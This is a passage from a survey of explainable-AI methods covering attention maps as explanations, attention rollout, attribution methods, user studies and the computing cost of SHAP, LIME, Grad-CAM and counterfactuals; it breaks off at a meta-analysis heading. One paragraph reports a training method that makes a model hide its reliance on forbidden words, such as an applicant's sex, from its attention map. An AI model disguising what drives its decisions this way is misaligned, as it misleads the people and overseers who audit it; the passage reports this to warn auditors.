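In "Attention is not Explanation" (2019), Jain and Wallace tested whether different attention weights would change a model's output. They first shuffled the weights for each text 100 times, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The output often barely moved, even when the original map had put most of the weight on a few words. They then used a program to search for weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones but kept the output within 0.01 of its original value (0.05 for question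 answering). In one negative film review, the original map highlighted "waste" and the alternative highlighted "was", but the model's score was 0.01 with both.

The mixing of words can also explain this result. Suppose the LSTM has already spread its prediction across the text, giving values of −1.8, −1.9 and −1.9 at three positions. Any attention weights that add up to 1 will then give a result between −1.9 and −1.8, so the map can highlight any of the three words without affecting the prediction.

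There were exceptions. When the model predicted from a discharge note that a patient had diabetes, changing the attention weights did change the output, probably because a few words in the note were decisive.

Jain and Wallace acknowledge that gradients and leave-one-out scores are not ground truth, and that a long text contains many irrelevant words whose importance ranking is mostly noise. They reply that these two measures usually agreed with each other considerably better than either did with attention. But Krishna and colleagues found that established attribution methods also disagree with each other, so a low correlation alone can't show which measure is wrong.

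### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but objected to the experiments with altered weights. A model learns to compute its attention weights together with everything else it learns, but Jain and Wallace had overwritten those weights separately for each text, so they hadn't shown that any trained model would produce the alternative maps. Wiegreffe and Pinter also thought it unreasonable to require an explanation to be the only possible one. The film reviews averaged 179 words, and a model that combines that many weighted positions into one score can reach the same score in many ways.

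They proposed four tests and ran them on six of the classification datasets, again with LSTMs. The first was to train a model whose attention weights were always equal. If it does as well as the original, attention isn't needed for the task and can hardly explain the predictions. They measured performance by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of positive cases a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right. Equal weights lowered F1 from 0.775 to 0.706 for diabetes, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 for one set of news articles and from 0.942 to 0.934 for another, so they dropped both news datasets from the remaining tests. This seems fair. The small drops in F1 also mean that some of Jain and Wallace's evidence came from models in which attention barely improved performance.

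For the second test, they trained eight models that differed only in their random starting values, to see how much attention maps normally vary. The maps were quite stable for short sentences from film reviews. They already varied a lot for patients without diabetes, so it is less remarkable that a search could find very different maps. This might not reassure a doctor, since two equally good models could highlight different words in the same patient's notes.

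The third test took the weights from a trained LSTM, froze them, and gave them to a simple model that processes each word without seeing its neighbours. If the weights mark informative words, they should help the simple model. The fourth test trained a complete adversarial model to make the same predictions as the original with attention maps as different as possible. For each text, the training minimised

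$$\text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b),$$

where the first term measures how far the adversarial model's prediction is from the original's, the second how far apart their attention weights are, and $\lambda$ sets how much the difference in weights counts. Wiegreffe and Pinter then also gave the adversarial weights to the simple model. These are its F1 scores:

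| Weights used by the simple model | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the ordinary LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the adversarial LSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The ordinary LSTM's weights helped the simple model on all four datasets, and helped more than weights the simple model had learned itself. So the LSTM's weights aren't arbitrary, and they tend to be larger for words that are informative for the task.

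Adversarial training also produced maps that differed from the originals by at least 0.4 on every dataset, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 0.69 (the maximum difference). The adversarial models lost practically no accuracy. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention can be manipulated, though less freely than Jain and Wallace's experiments suggested. They also take the poor scores in the table's last row as evidence that the adversarial maps are worse explanations than the originals.

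That row can also be read less favourably to attention. The adversarial LSTM for film reviews was as accurate as the ordinary one (0.905 compared with 0.902), but its attention weights were a worse guide to the informative words than equal weights. A model can therefore predict well while its attention map points to the wrong words, and this problem can't be detected from the accuracy figures.

### Two standards for an explanation

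The two papers disagree partly because they use different standards. Jain and Wallace wanted a faithful explanation, while Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that the answer depends on whether one wants a faithful explanation or only a plausible one. A prediction can have several plausible explanations, but only tests with people can show whether an attention map is one of them, and neither paper includes any. Wiegreffe and Pinter agree that the adversarial models are a reason to hesitate for anyone who wants the one faithful explanation.

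The findings of "Attention is not Explanation" and its reply, "Attention is not not Explanation", are compatible. Ordinary training tends to put weight on words that are informative across a dataset, as the scores of the simple model in the reply show. But someone reading an attention map in a decision aid wants to know whether the highlighted words produced this particular recommendation, and "Attention is not not Explanation" doesn't establish that.

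Attention maps can be manipulated, which matters when the person supplying the map has something to hide. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) describes a method by Pruthi and colleagues that trains a model to put little attention on forbidden words while still relying on them. A recruiter could use this method to produce maps with hardly any weight on words that reveal an applicant's sex, even though the model was using them. An attention map is therefore weak evidence that a model has ignored something.

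### Many heads, layers and vectors of different sizes

The 2019 exchange was about models with one attention layer. Most language models are now Transformers, which stack many such layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, each calculating its own queries, keys, values and weights. The standard version of BERT, a Transformer that researchers often use to classify text, has 12 layers of 12 heads, so it produces 144 maps for a single text.

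Anyone using attention maps as an explanation has to choose one head's map or combine several. Averaging over the heads is common, but it gives a head that hardly affects the output the same weight as any other. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) reports that specialised heads mattered most in the Transformer it examined and that the others could be removed.

Each layer also mixes more information from other words into each position. For *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) trained a six-layer Transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the model should rely on "key". They replaced each word in turn with a marker for an unknown word and measured how much the prediction changed. Attention weights agreed fairly well with these changes in the first layer, with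 a rank correlation of 0.69, but the correlations in the next five layers were 0.10, −0.11, −0.09, 0.20 and 0.29. Above the third layer, the weights in their examples were almost uniform, probably because every position contained similar information.

A Transformer also has residual connections, which carry each position's vector around the attention layer and add it to the layer's output. A position can therefore keep most of its own information even when its largest attention weights are on other positions, and the attention map doesn't show this.

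Finally, an attention map shows the weight on each word's value vector but not the vector's length, which also affects the layer's output. Suppose one word has a weight of 0.8 and a value vector of length 0.1, and another has a weight of 0.2 and a value vector of length 2. After weighting, the vectors have lengths of 0.08 and 0.4. The map would show the first word as four times as important, although the second can change the layer's output five times as much.

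In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) ran BERT on 992 pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs. They found that full stops, commas and the marker that separates the paragraphs regularly got remarkably large attention weights but had small vectors, so they added little information. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for the separator but only −0.06 for ordinary words.

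An earlier explanation was that a head puts its weight on the separator when it has nothing useful to collect, because the weights have to add up to 1. The small vectors support that explanation. Researchers later called such positions attention sinks. In a decision aid, an attention sink could make a comma look like the main reason for a diagnosis. Hiding the punctuation would make the map look more sensible but wouldn't fix the other problems.

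### Corrections to attention maps

Kobayashi and colleagues proposed displaying the length of each weighted vector instead of the weight, which fixes the problem of vector size within a layer. They tested this on a German-to-English translation model by checking whether the map linked each word to its correct translation. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% with weights and 25.0% with weighted vectors. Averaged over all layers, the rates were 68.5% and 60.4%, so choosing the right layer mattered far more than the correction.

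In the early layers, while the model was producing "student", the attention still pointed to the German for the previous word, "a". A display that matched each of these maps with the word being produced would be off by one word.

Vector lengths don't show how information moves from layer to layer. Attention rollout, by Abnar and Zuidema, traces it back to the original words. The method averages the heads in each layer, replaces the resulting attention matrix $W$ with $0.5W + 0.5I$, where the identity matrix $I$ represents the residual connection, and multiplies the matrices of all the layers together.

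The same model can produce three very different attention maps, depending on what the calculation includes. Suppose a two-layer model reads a two-word text. In the first layer, the first position takes 0.1 from its own word and 0.9 from the other, while the second position takes everything from its own word. In the second layer, the first position has a weight of 0.8 on itself and 0.2 on the second position. The second layer's map gives the first word 80%. Tracing the weights back through the first layer gives it only 8% (0.8 × 0.1), because the first position mostly contains information from the second word. Rollout also counts the residual connections, which changes the first position's weights to 0.55 and 0.45 in the first layer and to 0.9 and 0.1 in the second. The first word's share is then 49.5% (0.9 × 0.55).

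In the verb experiment, the last layer's attention weights had a correlation of 0.29 with the effect of replacing words. Rollout raised this to 0.71, and a related method called attention flow, which treats the weights as pipe capacities, raised it to 0.70. But on a smaller version of BERT trained to judge sentiment, the correlation with gradients was 0.09 for ordinary attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. The large improvement came from a small model trained for one grammatical task, so it may not occur in the models people use.

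Rollout includes only attention and residual connections. It leaves out the sizes of the value vectors and the other calculations between attention layers, so *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats its results as an approximation of how attention passes information on, not an exact account of how the model's internal vectors develop. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) describes rollout as closer than gradient-based methods to the way a Transformer moves information, but notes that it gives the same map for every label. If a scan shows signs of two diseases, a doctor couldn't use the map to see which region counted towards which diagnosis.

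Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, make the map depend on the label. They start at the output with a relevance of 1 for the chosen label and pass it backwards through the network, splitting it at each step so that the total stays the same. This covers all layers, including those that rollout leaves out. For each attention weight, they multiply its relevance by its gradient for the chosen label, set negative products to zero and average over the heads. They then combine the layers as rollout does:

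$$\bar{A}^{(b)} = I + \mathbb{E}_h\bigl(\nabla A^{(b)} \odot R^{(b)}\bigr)^{+}, \qquad C = \bar{A}^{(1)} \bar{A}^{(2)} \cdots \bar{A}^{(B)} .$$

Here $\nabla A^{(b)}$ and $R^{(b)}$ are the gradients and relevance scores of the attention weights in block $b$, $\mathbb{E}_h$ is the average over heads, and $C$ gives the final map. A head that doesn't affect the chosen label now contributes little. As in Grad-CAM, setting negative values to zero hides evidence against the label.

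Chefer and colleagues report a clear advantage over existing methods on images and text. In one test, they removed the highlighted parts of an image to see whether the prediction changed, which concerns faithfulness. On text, they compared the map with excerpts that people had marked as the reason for an answer, which is closer to plausibility.

*GMAR* (2025), one of several variants, uses gradients to weight the attention heads before applying rollout. Relevance propagation can also explain an output without building an attention map. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that the contributions in each layer should add up to the model's score for the predicted word, and that early versions of relevance propagation for Transformers skipped part of the network.

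Each correction makes the map depend less on attention weights and more on other quantities. The version by Chefer and colleagues is a feature attribution that uses attention weights as one input. It no longer displays numbers taken directly from the model, which was the original appeal of attention maps, and developers should test it as they would test SHAP or Grad-CAM.

### Using attribution methods instead

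If an attention map needs this much correction before it shows which words mattered, one could instead start with a method designed to show that. Bastings and Filippova argue that most papers on attention as explanation are trying to find which words mattered, usually for a developer who needs a faithful answer. They see no good reason to prefer attention for this. Attribution methods usually follow the whole computation from the words to the output, while attention weights describe only one point in it. Researchers even evaluate attention by comparing it with gradients, so they could use the gradients directly.

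Convenience isn't a strong reason to use attention maps as explanations either, because a gradient takes only one line of code and one additional pass through the network. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) describes a form of relevance propagation that also needs only one backward pass.

This seems right for developers, and equally for a loan officer who wants to know why the model gave its recommendation. But Bastings and Filippova concede that scoring single words explains a complicated model only in a very narrow sense. They show that attention is a poor choice among methods for scoring words, but not that such scores will help anyone decide.

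The case for attention maps is strongest in tasks that depend on attention. Bastings and Filippova cite work in which equal attention weights made a translation model much worse, while random weights hardly affected text classification. Much of the evidence against attention comes from classification, so it may not apply to translation. Bastings and Filippova also cite evidence that attribution methods link words to their translations better than attention weights do. But in a later test by Kobayashi and colleagues, weighted vectors from the best layer did this better than a gradient method, so a corrected attention map can compete on this task. A translator who knows both languages can also check each link, whereas a loan officer can't check a prediction about repayment in this way.

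Researchers can also reasonably study attention itself, for instance to find out what different heads do. Some models use a strict form of attention that selects a few words and bases the prediction only on those. The selected words are faithful by design to the extent that they show what the prediction could have depended on, but they don't show how the model used them.

### Tracing a language model's answer to its sources

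When a language model answers a question about a set of documents, a reader may use attention weights to see which passage the answer came from, but a passage's position can skew the result. Models that write text usually let each position use only earlier positions, so words near the beginning are available to more positions than words near the end. Abnar and Zuidema therefore warn that attention rollout and attention flow will favour words near the beginning unless someone corrects for this.

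*AtMan* (2023) tested rollout on such a model, using questions about text passages. It appended the answer to the prompt and traced attention back from the answer's words. Rollout's average precision was 23.1% and its recall 53.4%. AtMan's method, which alters the attention given to parts of the input and measures how the output changes, reached 73.7% and 93.4%. On images, rollout also put large false highlights on the last two patches. These results come from the paper that introduced the competing method, and it notes that rollout was meant for a different type of model, but the gap is large enough to make rollout a poor choice for showing a reader where an answer came from.

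Someone can test a claim that an answer came from a particular passage by deleting the passage and asking the question again. If the answer stays the same, it may have come from elsewhere in the documents or from the model's training. This test doesn't require attention weights, which companies that sell access to language models usually don't provide.

### Experiments with people

*Attention cannot be an Explanation* (Akula and Zhu, 2022) uses "attention" for any heatmap over an image and, despite its title, did not test attention weights. Akula and Zhu randomly assigned 180 people to one of eight explanation methods or to no explanation. The methods were applied to a convolutional network that classified photographs of birds and had no attention layers. Five of them produced heatmaps, namely Grad-CAM, its predecessor CAM, LIME, relevance propagation and a gradient method called SmoothGrad.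 The other three explained the predictions through concepts such as "stripes", through features that were present or absent, or through altered images that would get a different label.

After seeing examples, participants predicted which new images the network would get right and which it would get wrong. Akula and Zhu call the combined score "reliance", but it measures simulatability, since nobody had to identify a bird with the network's help. None of the five heatmap groups did significantly better than people without explanations. The groups with concepts and altered images did better than the heatmap groups. People rated the usefulness of the heatmaps between 1.5 and 2.1 out of 9, and that of the other three methods between 6.1 and 7.4.

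With about 20 people per group, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference was around 0.9 standard deviations or larger, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit from heatmaps. It is limited evidence that Grad-CAM and LIME don't help people predict a network's mistakes, and it has no bearing on the dispute about attention weights.

*User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (Carvallo, Parra and colleagues, 2025) used real attention weights. Five medical experts each sorted 200 research articles by type, such as systematic review or randomised trial. A Transformer suggested a type, gave its probability and highlighted words in the abstract using its last layer's attention weights, averaged over the heads. Uncorrected weights like these work worst as a guide to importance in a deep model. The four conditions showed the weights as background shading,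 as text brightness, as bars under the words, or not at all.

The experts did not find the highlighted words very helpful, giving them average ratings mostly between 1.6 and 2.6 out of 5, while the model's probability averaged above 4. They preferred shading or brightness to bars, although bars show exact amounts more clearly. For systematic reviews, shading scored 2.58 and bars 1.75. Mental effort was lowest with shading, but the experts felt least frustrated and thought they performed best with no highlighting. Carvallo and colleagues suspect this was because the experts already knew the plain interface.

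Five people are too few to settle which display is best, and their responses are opinions about helpfulness. Carvallo and colleagues did not report whether highlighting made the experts' classifications more accurate. Highlighting had little room to do so, because the model, with an average F1 score of 0.97, made few mistakes for an explanation to reveal.

Some evidence suggests that attention maps can help people work faster. Bastings and Filippova cite an experiment by Strout and colleagues in which people finished a task sooner with supervised attention than with ordinary or random attention. Developers train supervised attention to match words that people have marked. The map directs readers to a passage, which they judge for themselves, so it can save time without being faithful to the model. But readers may skip the rest of the text, which could be serious if the one sentence that contradicts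 a diagnosis isn't highlighted.

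## What each method costs to compute

An attention map uses weights that the model calculates anyway, while SHAP, LIME and counterfactual methods run the model again on altered inputs, often thousands of times. Their computation is best measured in model calls (runs of the model on one input), because that number doesn't depend on the computer. If the calls run one after another, the delay is the number of calls multiplied by the time per call. Graphics processors can run many inputs at once, which may shorten the delay considerably.

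### Calculating or sampling Shapley values

An exact Shapley value generally requires the model's output for every subset of the features. The three features in the loan example have eight subsets, but 20 features have $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$. At 1 millisecond per model call, explaining one applicant's result would take 17.5 minutes with 20 features and more than 12 days with 30. These times are for a comparison with a single baseline applicant. If SHAP averages over 100 past applicants instead, each subset requires 100 calls.

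Kernel SHAP fits its formula to a sample of the subsets of features. In *FastSHAP*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) found that it needed between 1,200 and 2,000 calls to the model per case to match the accuracy of their own faster method on data about news articles, census respondents and company bankruptcies. Even the bankruptcy data, with its 96 features, fell within this range. The SHAP library's default for 20 features is slightly more, at 2,088 subsets.

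Sampling subsets in pairs further reduces the number of model calls. For each subset it tries, the program also tries the opposite subset, which contains the features the first left out. In the loan example, an applicant with high debt and missed payments scores 30, and the opposite applicant, with only a short time in the job, scores 65. Shapley values depend only on the differences within such pairs, here −35, so adding 10 points to both scores would not change them. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) shows that with paired sampling, the fit also depends only on these differences. *PolySHAP* (2026) proves that paired Kernel SHAP gives the same estimates as a larger formula with a term for every interaction between two features. In experiments by Jethani and colleagues, pairing cut the number of calls to between 250 and 1,000.

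A program can also sample the orders in which features are added. With 10 features, an order and its reverse take 20 calls, while a pair of subsets takes two. *Shapley Values* (2025) finds that each pair of orders gives a more precise estimate, but favors pairs of subsets when model calls account for most of the computation. Jethani and colleagues got the opposite result, with paired orders taking 200 to 500 calls. Which method needs less computation probably depends on the model, and a developer can test both on a few cases.

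These methods choose their samples without using the results so far. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) instead fits a statistical model to the outputs already collected and uses it to pick the most informative pair of subsets to try next. Averaged over 14 test problems, this gave the lowest error at every number of calls tested, and it sometimes needed only about half as many calls as the best competitor. Choosing the pairs adds about a minute for 2,048 calls, compared with up to 23 hours in an earlier version. The simpler methods are still faster if a model call takes a hundredth of a second, but if it takes a tenth of a second or more, the new method is more accurate for the same total time. At a tenth of a second per call, 2,048 calls plus the extra minute take more than four minutes, which is a long time for an officer to wait.

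### Tree models

Many models for tabular data are ensembles of decision trees. Each tree asks a series of questions about the applicant and ends at a leaf, which holds a number, and the model adds up the numbers from all the trees. TreeSHAP uses this structure to avoid trying the subsets one by one. As it moves down a tree, it keeps track of what proportion of all subsets would reach each leaf. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) gives its running time as

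$$O(TLD^2) \quad\text{instead of}\quad O(TLM2^M),$$

where $T$ is the number of trees, $L$ the largest number of leaves in a tree, $D$ the maximum depth and $M$ the number of features. For 100 trees with 64 leaves each, a depth of 6 and 20 features, the first expression gives about 230,000 steps and the second about 134 billion. TreeSHAP also needs very little memory, which *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) puts at $O(D^2+M)$.

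Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026), in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, timed the standard SHAP program on 12 tree models. Explaining 1,000 cases took between 0.003 and 51.8 seconds on an ordinary processor. The slowest model, which had 10,000 trees and classified 784-pixel pictures of clothing, took 52 milliseconds per picture. Their own version replaces part of the calculation with an average over eight fixed points and was between 1.06 and 10.6 times as fast. XGBoost, a widely used library for tree models, has adopted it. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) reports a further average speedup of 5.5 times on graphics processors, though this figure comes from the developers' own test. An officer looking at one applicant would not notice any of these differences.

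Some faster versions of TreeSHAP have drawbacks. *Fast TreeSHAP* (2021) does part of the work in advance, which removes one factor of $D$ from the time per case, but storing the results takes $O(L2^D)$ memory per tree. A tree with 600 leaves and a depth of 16 would need about 39 million entries. *Linear TreeShap* (2022) is similarly fast and uses little memory, but Wettenstein and colleagues warn that rounding errors make it unreliable. They also found that the original TreeSHAP becomes inaccurate on trees deeper than 32 levels, where its scores no longer add up as they should, while their own version remained accurate.

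TreeSHAP is fast partly because its most common version estimates the effect of a missing feature from counts stored in the tree during training. As a result, it can give different explanations for two trees that always produce the same output. The version that compares each applicant with a sample of past cases doesn't use those counts, but it takes longer. Both are usually fast enough, so a developer should choose the one that makes the comparison the officer needs.

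### Why other models are harder

Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, proved that when features are independent, computing SHAP scores is exactly as hard as computing the model's average output. The scores add up to the actual output minus the average, so anyone who has the scores can work out the average. To get the scores from the average, they calculate the average several times, each time making the applicant's own feature values slightly more likely, and solve the resulting equations.

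Averages can be hard to compute because computing one can amount to counting. Suppose the loan model outputs 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, and all eight combinations of problems are equally common. If five of the eight are approved, the average output is 5/8. The applicant with all three problems gets 0, so that applicant's SHAP scores add up to 0 − 5/8 = −5/8, and multiplying by −8 gives the number of approved combinations. *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (2021) uses this relationship to show that a fast method for computing SHAP scores on arbitrary logical circuits would also give a fast way to count the inputs each circuit accepts. Problems at least as hard as this counting problem are called #P-hard, and computer scientists don't expect to find a fast general method for them.

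When features are independent, exact SHAP values are easy to compute for linear regression and single decision trees, but #P-hard for logistic regression and neural networks with sigmoid units. Logistic regression calculates a weighted sum of the features and converts it into a probability. The conversion causes the difficulty, so a bank can avoid it by explaining the sum instead of the probability.

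Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) compared several versions of SHAP in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*. For linear regression, single trees and ensembles that output a score, the single-baseline and marginal versions take polynomial time, even when the features depend on each other in certain ways. The conditional version is NP-hard when it is computed from a table of past cases. If the ensemble outputs only the class that most trees voted for, all three versions are hard. TreeSHAP explains each tree separately and adds up the results, which works when the model's output is the sum of the trees' scores but not when it is a yes-or-no decision based on that sum. So explaining a decision instead of a score, as Fernández-Loría and colleagues suggest, makes SHAP harder to compute and also changes what it explains.

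Every version of SHAP is generally hard to compute for neural networks. Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025), in *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, found an exception for networks whose internal values are all −1 or +1. SHAP takes polynomial time if such a network has few units in each layer, but limiting the number of layers doesn't help.

These results concern the worst case, so exact calculation may still be feasible for a particular network. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) divides the subsets into groups and calculates the highest and lowest effect a feature could have within each group. This gives guaranteed limits on the feature's Shapley value, and smaller groups bring the limits closer together. If the program had shown that high debt accounts for 13 to 18 lost points and missed payments for 22 to 29, it could stop, because their order could no longer change. The running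 time can still grow exponentially with the number of features, so the method is currently more useful for checking estimates than for a live decision aid.

### Heatmaps and trained explainers

Grad-CAM needs one ordinary run of the network and a partial backward pass, which computes gradients only as far back as the last convolutional layer. Storing 512 feature maps of 14 by 14 cells, along with their gradients, takes less than 1 MB. If a doctor wants separate heatmaps for several diseases, the program repeats only the backward pass.

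FastSHAP, by Jethani and colleagues, trains a second network to predict Shapley values directly, which moves the computation to a training stage. During training, the program picks random cases and subsets of their features, and penalises the network when the scores for a subset don't add up to that subset's effect on the model's output. This doesn't require true Shapley values for the training cases. Once trained, the network explains a new case in a single run.

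The table shows how long three methods took to explain 1,000 pictures from two collections, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, on one graphics processor.

| | CIFAR-10 (minutes) | Imagenette (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | 454 | 1,090 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| FastSHAP, after training | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Training FastSHAP | 694 | 146 |

Including training, FastSHAP takes less computation than Kernel SHAP after about 1,500 pictures from CIFAR-10 or 130 from Imagenette. It takes less than Grad-CAM only after more than half a million pictures from either collection, and a hospital that replaces its diagnostic model has to train FastSHAP again. FastSHAP therefore makes more sense as a replacement for Kernel SHAP than as a way to speed up heatmaps.

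In tests by Jethani and colleagues on Imagenette pictures, Kernel SHAP, the slowest method, took about 3,600 times as long as Grad-CAM but did not produce clearly better explanations. When they removed the areas each method ranked highest, the classifier's accuracy fell about as sharply with Grad-CAM as with FastSHAP, and less sharply with Kernel SHAP. When they kept only those areas, Kernel SHAP did slightly better than Grad-CAM.

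### LIME and the number of copies

LIME runs the model once for each altered copy of the input. By default, its library makes 5,000 copies for tables and text and 1,000 for images. Using fewer saves time but makes the scores less stable.

Suppose the fitted formula typically misses the model's output by 10 points, and half of the $n$ copies keep a given feature. If all copies counted equally, the standard error of that feature's score would be about $20/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.28 points with 5,000 copies, 0.63 with 1,000 and 2 with 100. The true error is larger because LIME weights copies by distance, so distant ones hardly count. Cutting the copies from 5,000 to 100 would make LIME 50 times as fast and its scores about seven times as noisy. This might be acceptable when one feature dominates, but with 20 features of similar importance the ranking could change from run to run. Fixing the random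 seed would produce the same ranking each time but wouldn't make it more accurate.

### Memory for attention maps

A language model can compute attention weights without ever storing them all. For a text of 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words), each attention head calculates 4,096 × 4,096 weights. With 32 heads in each of 32 layers and 2 bytes per weight, the total is

$$4096^2 \times 32 \times 32 \times 2 \approx 34.4 \text{ billion bytes},$$

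or about 34 GB for one document. A model with 7 billion parameters needs only 14 GB for the parameters themselves at the same precision. Doubling the length of the text would quadruple the memory for the maps.

Programs such as FlashAttention process attention in small blocks and discard each block's weights after use. This makes the model run faster but leaves no attention map to display. To get a map, a developer can switch to a slower program that returns the weights, or save the queries and keys and recalculate only the weights needed.

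The map for one position, such as the one from which the model produces its answer, contains 4,096 weights per head, or 8.4 MB across all heads and layers. Attention rollout needs the full grid from every layer but averages the heads first, reducing the total to about 1.1 GB. The method by Chefer and colleagues also uses a gradient for each weight, so storing all the weights and gradients at once would take at least 68 GB. The corrections that make attention maps more informative can therefore remove much of their computational advantage on long texts.

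### Searching for a counterfactual

How much computation a counterfactual takes depends on how the program searches and whether it has to prove that no closer one exists. If an application has 20 yes/no features and the officer wants an explanation with at most three changes, the program can try all 20 single changes, 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three, which takes 1,350 calls to the model. If each feature has five alternative values, the number rises to 147,350.

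A gradient search, as used by Wachter and colleagues and by DiCE, improves the altered application step by step. Each step needs a forward and a backward pass, which together take roughly as long as three model calls, so 500 steps take as long as about 1,500 calls. Running the search from five random starting points would raise this to about 7,500. A genetic search keeps a population of altered applications and repeatedly combines and modifies the best ones. It needs no gradients, so it works on tree ensembles, but 50 applications over 100 generations take 5,000 calls, and like a gradient search it may not find the closest counterfactual.

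Exact solvers can guarantee that a counterfactual is the closest one to the original input. This is easy for a single decision tree, because the solver can visit every leaf with the desired decision and check what would have to change to reach it. In an ensemble, one change can move the applicant to a different leaf in many trees at once, so the solver must consider combinations of leaves. For a neural network, it must prove that no closer input would change the decision. Such proofs are a task for neural network verification, which Boetius and colleagues describe as dealing with computationally hard problems. A solver may finish quickly on a small network but run for hours on a larger one, so a live system should set a time limit and show the best counterfactual found by then.

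### A budget for 10,000 cases a day

The next table compares the methods for a bank or hospital with 10,000 cases a day. It assumes 20 features and 1 millisecond per model call, with calls run one after another. The times for TreeSHAP, FastSHAP and Grad-CAM come from measurements by Wettenstein and colleagues and by Jethani and colleagues. The attention map is for the language model with 4,096 tokens, which takes much longer than a millisecond per run.

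| Method | Model calls per case | Extra memory | Delay per case | 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact SHAP, one baseline | 1,048,576 | 8 MB | 17.5 minutes | 121 days |
| Kernel SHAP, 2,000 subsets, one baseline | 2,000 | Under 1 MB | 2 seconds | 5.6 hours |
| Kernel SHAP, 2,000 subsets, 100 comparison cases | 200,000 | Up to 32 MB | 3.3 minutes | 23 days |
| TreeSHAP | None | Under 1 MB | 0.003 to 52 milliseconds | 0.03 seconds to 9 minutes |
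| FastSHAP | One run of the explainer | A second network | 2.4 milliseconds | 24 seconds, plus training |
| LIME, 5,000 copies | 5,000 | Under 1 MB | 5 seconds | 14 hours |
| Grad-CAM | 1, plus a partial backward pass | Under 1 MB | 18 to 23 milliseconds | 3 to 4 minutes |
| Attention map | 0 or 1 | 8 MB to 34 GB | At most one model run | At most 10,000 model runs |
| Counterfactual, up to three yes/no changes | 1,350 | Under 1 MB | 1.4 seconds | 3.8 hours |
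| Counterfactual, 500 gradient steps | About 1,500 | The model's intermediate values | 1.5 seconds | 4.2 hours |
| Counterfactual, genetic search | 5,000 | Under 1 MB | 5 seconds | 14 hours |

If the cases arrive evenly over an eight-hour day, a new one comes in every 2.9 seconds. One processor could keep up using Kernel SHAP with a single baseline, while LIME would need two processors. Either method could also run overnight if the bank doesn't need the explanations immediately.

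If each model call takes 100 milliseconds, LIME would need more than eight minutes per case, and explaining all 10,000 cases each day would keep 58 processors running continuously. Kernel SHAP with one baseline would need 24 processors. Computing times this long are a good reason to use paired sampling, to explain only the cases that an officer asks about, or to replace a general importance score with a few direct tests. For example, checking whether the applicant would be approved without the debt takes one call.

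### Reading time

An explanation also takes up the officer's time. VanNostrand and colleagues measured 6 to 8 minutes for 12 questions about counterfactuals, or 30 to 40 seconds per question, although answering test questions may take longer than glancing at an explanation at work. Highlighting can save reading time, as it did in the experiment by Strout and colleagues.

If reading an explanation adds 30 seconds per case, 10,000 cases a day take 83 hours of staff time, or about 12 seven-hour shifts. Even five seconds per case would add 14 hours, as much as the computing time for LIME in the table. An hour of an officer's time usually costs far more than an hour on one processor, so a bank with a fast model will generally save more by shortening the explanation than by computing it faster. Showing five features instead of 20 gives the officer much less to read, though it doesn't reduce the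 number of model calls.

For tree models, and for Grad-CAM on images, computing requirements are too small to influence the choice of method. They should decide the choice when model calls are slow or expensive, when the officer has to wait for the result, or when long texts make attention maps too large to store. Developers should also allow time for testing. Explaining each of 500 test cases ten times with LIME takes 25 million model calls, which is about seven hours at 1 millisecond per call but 29 days at 100 milliseconds.

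## What the pooled experiments show about each type of explanation

Most single experiments on explanations are too small to measure a modest improvement in decisions, so researchers combine them in a meta-analysis, which averages the results and gives more weight to the more precise ones. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combines 33 studies from 27 articles, three times as many articles as an earlier meta-analysis covered.

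### How Haag chose and combined the experiments

Haag searched three databases, followed up citations and found 235 articles that measured how well people did a task with the relevant kinds of explanation. Haag excluded 82 of these because they had no control group working with AI advice alone or with no help. Another 47 were excluded for unsuitable designs, including within-subject experiments, where effects can carry over between conditions. People also had to see the explanation while deciding, and their decisions had to be marked right or wrong. Haag left out experiments in which people predicted the model's output, so the results don't cover simulatability.

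The outcome was each group's share of correct decisions. Haag converted every comparison into a standardised mean difference, using Hedges' g, and averaged them with a random-effects model, which assumes that the true effect varies from one experiment to another:

$$\bar g = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, g_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{s_i^2 + \tau^2}.$$

Here $g_i$ is the result of comparison $i$, $s_i^2$ is its sampling variance, and $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true effects. When several explanation groups shared one control group, Haag divided the control group's size among them so that the same people weren't counted several times.

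### The average gain

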